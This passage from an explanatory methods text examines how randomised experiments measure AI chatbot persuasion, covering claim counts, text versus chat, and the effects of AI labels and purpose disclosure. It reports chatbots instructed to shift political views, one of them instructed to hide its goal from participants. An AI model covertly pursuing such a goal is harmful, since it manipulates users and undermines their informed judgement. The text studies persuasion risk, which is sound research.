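Randomising the message itself is more reliable. At the third turn, for example, the computer could randomly choose whether the chatbot offers the exemption or cites the study. The difference in final support would then be the average effect of that choice, with no need to match histories. That effect would apply only to residents still chatting at the third turn, and it might differ at another point in the conversation. The average also depends on the mix of conversations. An insult could greatly reduce support in polite exchanges but have no effect in hostile ones, so two studies might report different averages only because one had more polite participants.

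Researchers can also restrict both sides to a menu of messages, so that more conversations share the same history and can be compared. But participants then can't raise objections the researchers didn't think of, and allowing such objections is one of the main reasons to use live conversation.

### Participants who change the model's position

A participant can alter the treatment even when the model has firm instructions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how participants and the model influenced each other. The study gave each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The model had instructions to oppose the participant's initial view, and in one group it also had personal information about the participant.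 A third group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

People who talked to the standard chatbot changed their agreement with the motion by an average of 0.87 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.75 in the group that only read, and the estimated difference of 0.12 was not statistically significant. After the debate, the researchers also gave the model the transcript and had it rate its agreement with the motion, as participants did. The standard chatbot's rating ended 1.19 points from its assigned position, and the average gap between it and the participant halved, from 3.46 to 1.71.

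One debate was about whether apps should be allowed to sell precise location data. When a participant called the practice dystopian, the model replied that it understood the concern and moved towards the participant's position. The model often partly conceded in this study, and how much it conceded depended on what participants wrote. The result for human opinion therefore applies to a model instructed to disagree, and it doesn't show how people would respond to one that kept disagreeing. Jiang and colleagues also counted opinion change in either direction, so a participant who became more convinced of her original view counts the same as one who moved towards the model's.

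The size of the model's shift is less certain. The researchers collected the model's rating only after the debate and used its assigned position as the starting point. That position was usually near one end of the scale, so the rating could change little except towards the participant's side. Some of the shift might therefore have appeared whatever the participant wrote. Pairing the model with a scripted user who asks only neutral questions would show how much of the shift appears without any attempt to persuade it.

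The personalised model shifted by 1.48 points, 0.29 more than the standard one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies influence in both directions, but the difference between the models has a standard error of about 0.17, so it could be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the persuasive strategy in each message and judge whether the other side then changed its stance. Participants changed their stance after 83% of the model's questions about outside sources or organisations, compared with 45% of its general questions about the topic. These percentages don't show that chatbots would persuade better if they asked more about sources, because the model asked different questions depending on what people had written, and only the 73 participants whose opinion had changed by the end were included. The labels add further error, since the strategy labels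 scored only 73.3% for accuracy when a researcher checked a sample.

### Why counting claims can mislead

The same problem affects the popular claim that chatbots persuade because they supply a lot of information. Suppose the city tests one persuasive prompt. Half of the residents who talk to the chatbot are open to changing their minds, and half are not. Neither group would change their minds in a neutral chat.

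| Residents | Factual claims received | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| Open: they ask questions and follow up the answers | 20 | 12 points |
| Closed: they give short replies and finish early | 5 | 2 points |

The persuasive chat's average effect is (12 + 2) ÷ 2 = 7 points. This estimate is sound because the neutral group has the same mix of open and closed residents.

The researcher then notices that residents who received more claims moved further. She divides the difference in movement by the difference in claims, (12 − 2) ÷ (20 − 5), and gets 0.67 points per claim. But the table would look the same if facts had no effect. The open residents might have moved 12 points after any friendly discussion, and received more claims only because they asked more questions.

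Adjusting for first ratings doesn't solve this, since an open-minded resident and a closed-minded one may both start at 40. Asking about openness beforehand would help only to the extent that the questions measured it. A resident may also ask for more details because she is already changing her mind during the chat.

Randomly assigning some conversations to a second prompt that adds ten claims could show whether the claims themselves persuade people. If each claim adds 0.67 points, the average effect should rise from 7 to 13.7 points with the second prompt. If participants' openness explains the whole link between claims and persuasion, the average should stay at 7.

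Real conversations do vary this much. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reused a persuasion prompt from the *Levers* experiments, the median conversation contained 7 checkable claims, but 52 of the 1,500 conversations contained none. The topic matters as well as the participant, since total claims ranged from 69 on one issue to 487 on another. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the average in the *Levers* experiments. The researchers suspect their newer model is the reason, but they didn't test the two models side by side.

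A randomised trial can also include analyses that show only correlations. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) describes a trial about parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. A computer randomly assigned parents to four groups, so differences between the groups are experimental evidence. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used one model to list 23 persuasion strategies and another to rate how much of each the conversations contained. They then tested which strategies went with stronger intentions afterwards. They had not randomly assigned the strategies, so if the chatbot reassured worried parents and gave practical details to those who had nearly decided, practical details would seem to work better even if they made no difference.

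The right experiment for the whole conversation is hard even to describe. To give the troll the therapist's conversation, the researcher would need him to write the therapist's replies. If he only read the transcript, he would be an observer in a scenario experiment.

### Testing whether facts or empathy persuade

The *Levers* experiments provide stronger evidence on facts than the city's count of claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared whole groups, using the average number of claims and the average opinion for each of their eight prompts. A computer had assigned the prompts at random, so each group had about the same mix of open and closed people. Groups that received more claims also tended to change their opinions more, and differences in openness can't explain this. With only eight prompts, though, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The estimated correlation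 was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

As with fixed texts, the prompts may also have changed more than one feature. Another result from the same experiments suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. When the system sent the most promising of several draft replies, the open models became 2.32 points more persuasive but made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 0.30 points per claim across prompts, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the gain probably came from something else, such as which claims the model made or how it presented them.

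Researchers can try to isolate the effect of claims by using the randomly assigned prompt as an **instrument**, meaning a source of variation in the number of claims that has nothing to do with participants' traits:

**effect per claim = difference in average opinion between prompts ÷ difference in average claims between prompts**

If the city's second prompt adds 10 claims and raises support by 2 points, the estimate is 0.2 points per claim. Fresh and Shin explain that this calculation is valid only if the prompt affects opinion solely through the number of claims and never reduces the number someone receives. Both assumptions are doubtful here, since the prompt may also change the chatbot's tone, and some residents may see so many statistics that they leave early and receive fewer claims. Even if both hold, the estimate applies only to residents whose conversations the prompt changed.

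Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar two-step method. They predicted the number of claims from the randomly assigned conditions, then used that prediction to explain opinion. The predicted number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. This is good evidence that conditions with more claims persuade more, but other differences between those conditions could also explain the effect.

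The comparison with expert humans imposed limits on message length and speed at random, which supports a causal conclusion about length and speed, but not about the number of claims alone. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for all claims. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to include an argument that suits the person, or people could take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. An experiment could test the last explanation by randomly adding weak but true claims, which should help very little unless people respond to the length of the list rather than its content.

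A chatbot may write more warmly to friendly participants, who may also be more willing to agree with it. Warmth and persuasion would then be correlated even if warmth had no effect. Randomising the chatbot's style avoids this problem. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes in style affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently change people's decisions to donate.

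## Fixed messages and live conversation compared in the same experiment

To learn whether conversation persuades more than a fixed message, researchers have to randomly assign people to one or the other within the same experiment. Two experiments described earlier did this, one by Doudkin and colleagues on environmental behaviour and one by Jiang and colleagues on controversial topics. Neither found a clear general advantage for conversation. Other teams have compared the two on political issues, with conflicting results.

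### Four comparisons of text and chat

In two of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned some participants to read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation moved opinion further than the message by 2.94 points on the 100-point scale when GPT-4o produced both, and by 3.60 points when GPT-4.5 did. The paper also gives these gains as 41% and 52%, so the effect of the text alone follows from a division:

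**effect of text = gain from conversation ÷ relative gain**

The short message therefore moved people by 2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points for GPT-4.5, while the conversations moved them by about 10.1 and 10.5 points. The message had about 70% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and about two thirds for GPT-4.5. If these averages held for everyone, a campaign using the text would need to reach only about one and a half times as many people to produce the same total shift.

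Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. In May 2024 they ran two American studies, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. One group read a general message, and a second read a message tailored to their background. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the model presented arguments. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model used a counselling technique of asking questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

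The researchers had predicted that the interview would work best and the general message worst. Instead, the general message did about as well as the conversation with arguments, and the interview was often the weakest treatment. The treatments moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, except for the interview on immigration, which had no significant effect.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran a smaller comparison in Hebrew. Their 200 participants answered five yes/no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Fifty then discussed all five questions with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, fifty read five paragraphs written by a model, and the other hundred talked to a person or read a person's paragraphs. People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4% after reading the model's text.

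In the fourth comparison, reported in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to move Americans towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. He excluded people who had already chosen the midpoint. In this experiment, 277 people read a list of ten arguments, five for each side, and 287 chatted with GPT-4o, which could draw on the same list. Readers ended 0.24 scale units closer to the midpoint and chatbot users 0.14 units closer.

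The difference between the text and the chatbot is 0.10 units in the text's favour and could easily be due to chance. The standard errors that Walter reports give a 95% interval from about 0.27 units in favour of the text to 0.07 in favour of the chatbot. Participants enjoyed the chatbot much more than the text and felt that it addressed their own concerns better, but there is no sign that it persuaded them more.

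### Adverts, and what seven pooled studies can settle

Campaigns may care less about how chatbots compare with a 200-word message than about how they compare with the adverts campaigns already run. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le report two experiments with 19,145 people and seven 2025 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a campaign advert on only one issue, whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a 30-to-60-second video advert raised it by 13.5.

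The second advert comparison, on the minimum wage, provides weaker evidence. Because of a survey fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advert, so Chen, Kalla and Le moved them into the control group and took the advert's effect from an earlier experiment, which had found 9.7 percentage points. After the researchers reweighted that experiment's participants to resemble the new sample, the estimate fell to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots had a larger effect than the advert on either estimate, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the reweighting, which can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured.

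Even the randomised comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The advert was a video with a human advocate, while the chatbot communicated in writing. The median chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, whereas a person speaking at an ordinary pace says perhaps 75 to 150 words in an advert of that length. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, provided that people would agree to either, but the chatbots may have been more persuasive simply because they could present several times as much argument.

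The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues also includes both formats, but it does not establish which one works better. Its pooled difference between models and humans was almost zero, though the estimates varied widely. The researchers tested whether interaction type, model or subject area explained this variation. None was significant on its own, but together the three explained about 82% of the variance between studies.

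That 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because the joint analysis estimates about six coefficients from only 12 results. Those results cover just seven combinations of model family, format and subject area. GPT-4 is the only model family that appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its texts were about health. Separating the effect of format from that of subject therefore requires assuming that the gap between health and politics is the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and seven studies are too few to check that assumption.

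A more basic problem is that every estimate in the meta-analysis compares a model with a human in the same format. If conversation adds 3 points to the effect of both, the difference between them does not change, and the meta-analysis can't detect the gain. A significant result for interaction type would have shown in which format models do better relative to humans, not whether conversation persuades more than text.

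### Why the results differ

The four direct comparisons gave people very different texts and conversations.

| Experiment | Text | Conversation with a model | Group without persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One message of 200 words | 7 turns and 9 minutes on average | Yes |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message, newly written for each person | Exactly 6 turns | Yes, one with a text and one with a chat |
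| Havin and Kleinman | Five paragraphs, one per topic | No set length, five topics | No |
| Walter | One list of ten arguments | A median of 5 arguments | No |

In *Levers*, a model could supply far more information in seven turns of conversation than in a 200-word message. If each factual claim adds roughly 0.30 points, as estimated earlier, a GPT-4o conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to account for the 2.94-point gap between them. Conversations averaged only 5.6 claims across all conditions. GPT-4o may have made more than that, and the 0.30 estimate is uncertain, but the number of claims probably explains only part of the gap.

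In Walter's experiment, people who read the text saw all ten arguments, whereas the median chatbot conversation included four of those and one other. The format with more information thus had the larger estimated effect in both experiments, which fits the idea that information matters more than the chance to reply. But half of the ten arguments supported what the reader already thought, and a balanced list may be unusually good at moving people to the middle. The same list might do badly at winning people over to one side.

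Argyle and colleagues come closest to holding the arguments constant. They had GPT-4o summarise in one sentence the main argument each participant received, and the summaries were similar across treatments. This rules out the possibility that participants in different formats received different main arguments. The formats may still have differed in how many facts they contained, because a paragraph with one statistic and a conversation with ten can have the same summary. For the interview, the researchers instructed the model not to introduce new arguments. Its weak results suggest that answering questions about one's own views has little persuasive effect without new information, at least with those instructions.

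In Walter's chatbot group, each additional argument was associated with 0.10 units less movement towards the middle, the opposite of the pattern for claims in *Levers*. This is probably because the model kept arguing with people who weren't convinced, so their resistance would have produced the extra arguments. Counting arguments within conversations therefore doesn't establish whether more arguments make a conversation more persuasive.

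**Time on task.** A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the average *Levers* conversation lasted nine minutes. The treatments of Argyle and colleagues lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, so their conversations had less time to outperform the messages. Havin and Kleinman's results count against this explanation, because chatting took much longer than reading but changed almost the same share of answers. But their participants had to divide that time among five topics and may have spent little of it on each.

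None of the four experiments randomly varied time. But in the comparison with elite debaters, limits on length and pace reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, more than the difference between conversation and text in *Levers*.

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4, an older model than those in *Levers*. A weaker model could write one coherent message but be poor at sustaining an argument over several turns. This can't be the whole explanation, since Walter used GPT-4o and also found no advantage for the chatbot.

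The instructions may matter more. In both experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le told half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to use facts and evidence, an instruction taken from *Levers*. The table shows the second experiment's effects on the share of people who moved to the chatbot's side, in percentage points, averaged across both issues and both directions of argument.

| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
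|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so most of the differences between columns could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is less likely to be, because GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, with standard errors of about 1 point. Across all models, the instruction to use facts produced no overall gain, whereas in *Levers* it was the most effective of eight instructions.

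A team that compares a GPT-5 conversation with a text could therefore find the conversation much more persuasive than the text or about as persuasive, depending on which of two sensible instructions it chose. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning conversations to eight persuasion strategies. Walter used one set of instructions for the chatbot and one text, so his result could change if either were better written.

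**Topic and outcome.** Few people are likely to have rehearsed a position on most of the issues in *Levers*. Argyle and colleagues chose two of the most divisive subjects in American politics, one of them immigration, which Walter also chose. If people have already heard the arguments, a conversation may have little to add to a short text. But some people can be persuaded on immigration, as the 20-point shift on college fees shows. That question was also narrow, and the chatbots argued about exactly the policy that participants then rated. Argyle and colleagues averaged the answers to three broader questions, on border spending, immigrant numbers and business visas, and an argument that changed someone's mind about one of these might leave the other two answers unchanged. This could explain why all of their effects were small, but not why the text did as well as the conversation, unless a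 conversation is more likely than a short message to stay on one narrow point.

An experiment has enough **statistical power** if it would probably detect a real difference of a given size. Argyle and colleagues had about 310 people in each group and calculated that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. They would almost certainly have detected a 2.94-point advantage for conversation, as in *Levers*. But that was a 41% advantage over text, and Argyle and colleagues' texts moved people by only about 3 points. A 41% advantage would then be about 1.2 points, which the study could easily have missed. The two papers therefore contradict each other if conversation adds a fixed number of points to a text's effect, but not if it increases that effect by a fixed percentage.

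The Hebrew study could have missed much larger differences. Each group gave 250 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between chatting and reading would run from about 6 percentage points in favour of the text to 8 in favour of the bot. Answers from the same person are probably related, so the true uncertainty may be greater. Havin and Kleinman also report a Bayes factor of 13.41 for this comparison. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They interpret theirs as strong evidence that the formats are equally effective, but they label it BF10, which normally means evidence for a difference. The label is presumably wrong, since the two percentages are so close. Either way, fifty people per group are too few to establish that the formats are equivalent.

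**The control group.** If text and conversation share a control group, its average cancels out when researchers compare them:

**(conversation − control) − (text − control) = conversation − text**

The choice of control can't explain the 2.94-point gap in *Levers*, but it does affect the 41% advantage. If the control group had ended 1 point closer to the model's position, the text's effect would have been 6.2 points rather than 7.2, and the same gap would have been a 48% advantage. Argyle and colleagues had one control group read about board games and another chat about them. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcomes, which suggests that simply chatting with a model doesn't shift political attitudes.

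Neither the Hebrew study nor Walter's comparison of text and chat had a control group. In the Hebrew study, many answers may have changed because people were answering the same questions twice. The results give some reason to suspect this. After conversations, people were more likely to change an answer if the other side had disagreed with it, as persuasion would predict. But people who read the bot's text were not reliably more likely to keep an answer if the bot agreed with it. The conversations could therefore have persuaded people more than the text did, even if the total number of changed answers was similar.

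Walter did have a control group in an earlier experiment on aid to Ukraine, where his chatbot moved people 0.39 units closer to the midpoint than a "neutral" chatbot did. But the neutral chatbot was instructed to make participants more confident in their existing view. Some of the 0.39 difference may come from the neutral chatbot keeping people where they were, so the figure can't serve as a baseline for the later comparison with text.

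Differences in information and statistical power explain more of the disagreement than the other possible explanations do. The *Levers* result is strong evidence that a typical conversation with a capable model persuades more than one short message from the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues say they demonstrate this "conclusively", which is fair for the conversations and messages they tested. They didn't test whether people would have changed their views as much after reading everything the model could have told them.

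### How to isolate the chance to reply

When participants can reply, they have to put their own thoughts into words, and the model can respond to them. A study of biased writing assistants, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 with about 2,500 participants, suggests that putting thoughts into words may matter even without a conversation. AI suggestions that appeared while people were writing moved their views more than the same kind of content did as static text. The assistants didn't debate with people, so the result can't show how much answering objections adds to a chatbot's persuasive effect. It does suggest that future experiments should measure the effect of writing separately from the effect of getting an answer.

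The city with the planned traffic charge could do this by preparing a list of 12 facts and randomly assigning residents to four groups:

- **Conversation.** The resident replies after each message, and the model's next message responds to her.
- **Writing without an answer.** She writes down her thoughts at the same points, but the next message is the same whatever she writes.
- **Reading only.** She reads the same prepared messages at the same pace and can't write anything.
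- **Neutral chat.** She chats about gardening for the same length of time.

The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of getting an answer, and the difference between the second and third would be the effect of writing. Residents in the second group should know in advance that nobody will respond, or they may get annoyed with a chatbot that seems to ignore them. All residents should pass a short typing test before assignment, as in *Levers*, to limit differences in dropout between the groups.

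The three persuasive groups have to match in facts, length and time. The model in the conversation group could choose the order and wording of the 12 facts but would have to use all of them and add no others. The city could control message length with the running adjustment that researchers used for the AI in the debater comparison, and send the prepared messages at the same pace as the live ones. As in any fixed-message experiment, the city should also prepare many versions of the text.

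Another way to match the groups is to show each reader the chatbot's messages from one other resident's conversation, with the original delays, so that facts, length and timing are identical. The drawback is that the chatbot wrote those messages for someone else. A resident who drives to work at nine would read a reply about night buses, which she never asked about. If her opinion changed less than that of the person who did ask, the reason could be that the text confused her rather than that she couldn't reply.

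Matching the facts also prevents people from getting information specific to their situation, which is an ordinary benefit of conversation. A resident who works nights could normally ask about an exemption that is irrelevant to most other people. In the matched experiment, either everyone learns about the exemption or nobody does. A campaign that wants to know how much it would gain from a chatbot should therefore add a fifth group that has an unrestricted conversation. Comparing that group with the readers would measure the total advantage of conversation, including any extra information and time.

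Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

**n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²**

The relevant standard deviation is 27 × 0.6 = 16.2, using the earlier standard deviation of 27 and correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 460 people per group. If matching the information shrinks conversation's advantage to 1 point, detecting it takes about 4,100 per group.

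## How participants' knowledge of the experiment affects the result

Two residents could have the same conversation about the traffic charge and respond differently because one knows more about the experiment. A resident may know that she is in a study, that the messages she receives come from an AI, that the AI wants to change her mind, or which answer the researchers expect. Knowing any of these things could raise or lower the measured effect.

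| What the resident knows | Why support might rise more | Why it might rise less |
|---|---|---|
| She is in a study | She reads closely because she is paid to | Nothing depends on her answer, so she pays little attention |
| The source is an AI | She thinks it is well informed, or sees no point in arguing with it | She distrusts machines on political questions |
| The source wants to persuade her | She appreciates an open case and hears it out | She looks for flaws in what it tells her |
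| Which answer the researchers expect | She gives that answer to be helpful | She gives a different one to show independence |

A participant who guesses which answer the researchers expect may change what she reports without changing her opinion. The other kinds of knowledge about the experiment can change the opinion itself.

Participants in paid surveys know they are in a study, so researchers can measure the effect of that knowledge only outside surveys. Within surveys, several teams have randomly varied what else participants know about the experiment.

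### Labels on fixed messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether people resist a text more when they know that an AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 American adults read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. All participants thought they were taking a public opinion survey until the researchers explained the purpose at the end.

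Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. With the AI label, it rose by 1.04 points less than with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and by 0.11 points more than with no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more). The comparison with no label is more relevant to laws that require AI labels, because human-written texts would normally have no label. On these topics, an AI label would probably reduce the rise in support by less than 2 points, if at all.

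Gallegos and colleagues had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the 9.74-point change between the two ratings would have happened anyway. They also chose issues on which few people have firm views. Neither choice biases the comparison between labels, but the labels might matter more for a message about a well-known controversy.

Most participants believed what they read about the author, including 94.6% of those with the AI label. When the researchers excluded people who didn't, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. This estimate is less trustworthy because the exclusions removed more people from the human-label group than from the AI-label group. People who doubt a stated author may be harder to persuade, so the remaining groups may differ in more than the label. Among older participants, the AI label reduced the shift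 by 3.13 points (0.46 to 5.80) compared with the human label.

Earlier studies of AI labels had conflicting results. A survey by Rogiers and colleagues describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI, and another in which people rated an AI adviser as less competent but did not rate its advice lower. Both experiments measured ratings, and people may think less of an AI author but still accept its arguments.

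### Believing that a person is replying

In a conversation, people's beliefs about their partner can also change what they write. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to another participant.

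People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They wrote fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't bother to argue with an AI because they think its position is fixed. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so those who argue less are easier to persuade.

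The team tested this explanation in three ways. They told participants that the AI could be persuaded, gave them the goal of persuading their partner, or replaced the conversation with a one-way message. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank or disappeared each time. These tests are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion, because the researchers deliberately changed the situation. The one-way result also fits the label experiment, in which nobody could reply and the label made little difference. But Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it does not establish how much this explanation matters compared with the content of the messages.

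The advantage may also depend on the topic. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs by a similar amount whether people thought it was an AI or a human. One possible reason for the difference is that people can easily think of arguments for exercising in the evening, whereas changing their minds about a conspiracy theory may depend more on facts they haven't heard.

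Tomaino's results complicate comparisons between AI and human persuaders. In the experiment with elite debaters, researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human, but people could probably tell it was an AI when it sent almost 300 words in less than a second. If people argue less with a partner they take for an AI, some of the AI's lead could have come from people recognising it. The constrained AI wrote short, delayed messages, which removed much of its information but may also have made it seem human. It could therefore have been less persuasive partly because people thought they were talking to a human.

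### Revealing that the chatbot wants to persuade

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested information about a chatbot's identity separately from information about its purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot based on the model gpt-5.6-terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which the *Levers* experiments had found fairly large effects, and presented the chat as campaign outreach. A computer randomly selected what participants saw before the chat.

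| Information about the chatbot | Participants | Rise in support (0–100 scale) | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| It is an AI | 494 | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| It is an AI with instructions to change your opinion | 497 | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label made almost no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. After adjustment for first ratings, support rose by 0.06 points more with the label than without it (90% interval from 1.97 less to 2.08 more). Among people who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% remembered seeing a label. This result is compatible with Tomaino's because he compared people who believed different things about their partner.

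Telling participants about the chatbot's purpose reduced the rise in support by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). These participants saw a card for at least ten seconds that gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and part of its actual instructions, including one not to reveal its goal. A banner repeated the warning throughout the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge they can't separate the effects of these elements. Some people may have resisted because the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and others because it had instructions to hide its goal.

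The researchers say the full disclosure cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. The 6.83-point difference comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, but the proportional reduction also depends on how much opinions would have changed without persuasion, which the experiment didn't measure. If 2 points of each group's rise would have happened anyway, the true effects would be 10.6 points for participants given no information and 4.3 for those given the full disclosure, a reduction of about 59%.

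Some participants may not have taken in the information, since only 79.1% remembered it afterwards. A few people who had seen only the AI label also claimed to remember it, so the difference in recall between the two groups was 77.7 percentage points. The researchers used the random assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect on people who remembered the disclosure because they had received it:

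**effect among those who remembered = 6.66 ÷ 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points**

The figure of 6.66 is the reduction from a slightly different model. The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who later forgot it. This may be wrong, because someone can become wary at the start of a chat and forget why by the end.

Participants who knew the purpose wrote slightly more messages than people with no information (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0). They also reported more counterarguing, meaning that they looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. This fits the idea that counterarguing protects people from persuasion. But the researchers asked about it after the second opinion rating, so they can't establish that it caused the smaller shift in opinion.

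### A short warning about language models in general

Orchinik and Rand's September 2026 preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans that tested whether people need to know a particular chatbot's purpose to resist its persuasion. Before the chat, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident but be wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side.

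In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics with 1,216 people. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, although the interval just included zero. A third group was also told which side the model would take, and they shifted 3.50 points less than people who got no warning. Naming the side seemed to add little, but the intervals were more than 6 points wide, so a useful benefit can't be ruled out.

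Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). Their pooled estimate in points is a reduction of 2.06, only about a quarter of the pooled 8.42-point shift among people who saw no warning. The figures probably differ because the percentage compares the warning's effect with the shift on each topic, while the averages in points give different weights to the two experiments. The evidence that warnings reduce persuasion is good, but it is less certain that they reduce it by about half.

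The model almost always argued against the participant's first answer, so some of the 8.42-point change could be drift from careless answers, as in the fitness experiment with Charlie. Orchinik and Rand say this change is not a clean estimate of persuasion, whereas the comparison between people with and without a warning is. In the second experiment, more people dropped out of the warning groups (10.3% and 11.6%, compared with 7.9%), but leaving out the group with the highest dropout rate barely changed the pooled result.

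The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole. Participants may have become more careful about one political conversation without becoming suspicious of chatbots in general. The experiments don't show whether warned participants would also resist an accurate and useful argument.

### What to make of the consent form

According to an AFP report, Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), participants in the *Levers* and election experiments were told in advance that they would be speaking with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this had little effect on how far participants' views shifted, since people recognise a chatbot anyway. But the *Levers* and election experiments may overstate what a chatbot could achieve by posing as a human on social media, because people might argue more with one they took for a person.

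A consent form that reveals the aim is a bigger concern. If the city writes "a chatbot will try to change your mind about the traffic charge", residents in both the persuasive and the neutral group read it, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the experiment then measures the effect on people who expect persuasion. That may be the right quantity for a campaign that announces its chatbot, but it could greatly understate the effect of one that doesn't. Residents who dislike the idea may also refuse to take part, so those who remain may be easier to persuade.

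One sentence in a long consent form should have less effect than a card people can't skip and a banner that stays on the screen. Still, the card and banner had a 6.83-point effect, about twice the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o in *Levers*. A difference in consent forms could therefore look like a difference between models, so readers who compare models across papers should check what participants knew about the chatbot's purpose.

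### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also guess that the researchers hope it succeeds. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether such guesses change people's answers. They repeated five kinds of political survey experiment with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't noticeably change the results. Even participants who were paid to give the expected answers didn't do so consistently.

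*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises another explanation for these results. People who click through a survey without reading it can't act on a hint about its purpose. If inattention was the reason, the results are less reassuring about live conversation, where participants have to read messages closely enough to answer them.

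The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put limits on demand effects by giving participants hints in opposite directions. The city could tell some residents that it expects people to support the charge more after the chat, and tell others that it expects people to support it less. If the persuasive effect is 9 points with the first hint and 6 with the second, the effect without any hint should lie between 6 and 9, provided that residents' own guesses influence them no more than the hints do.

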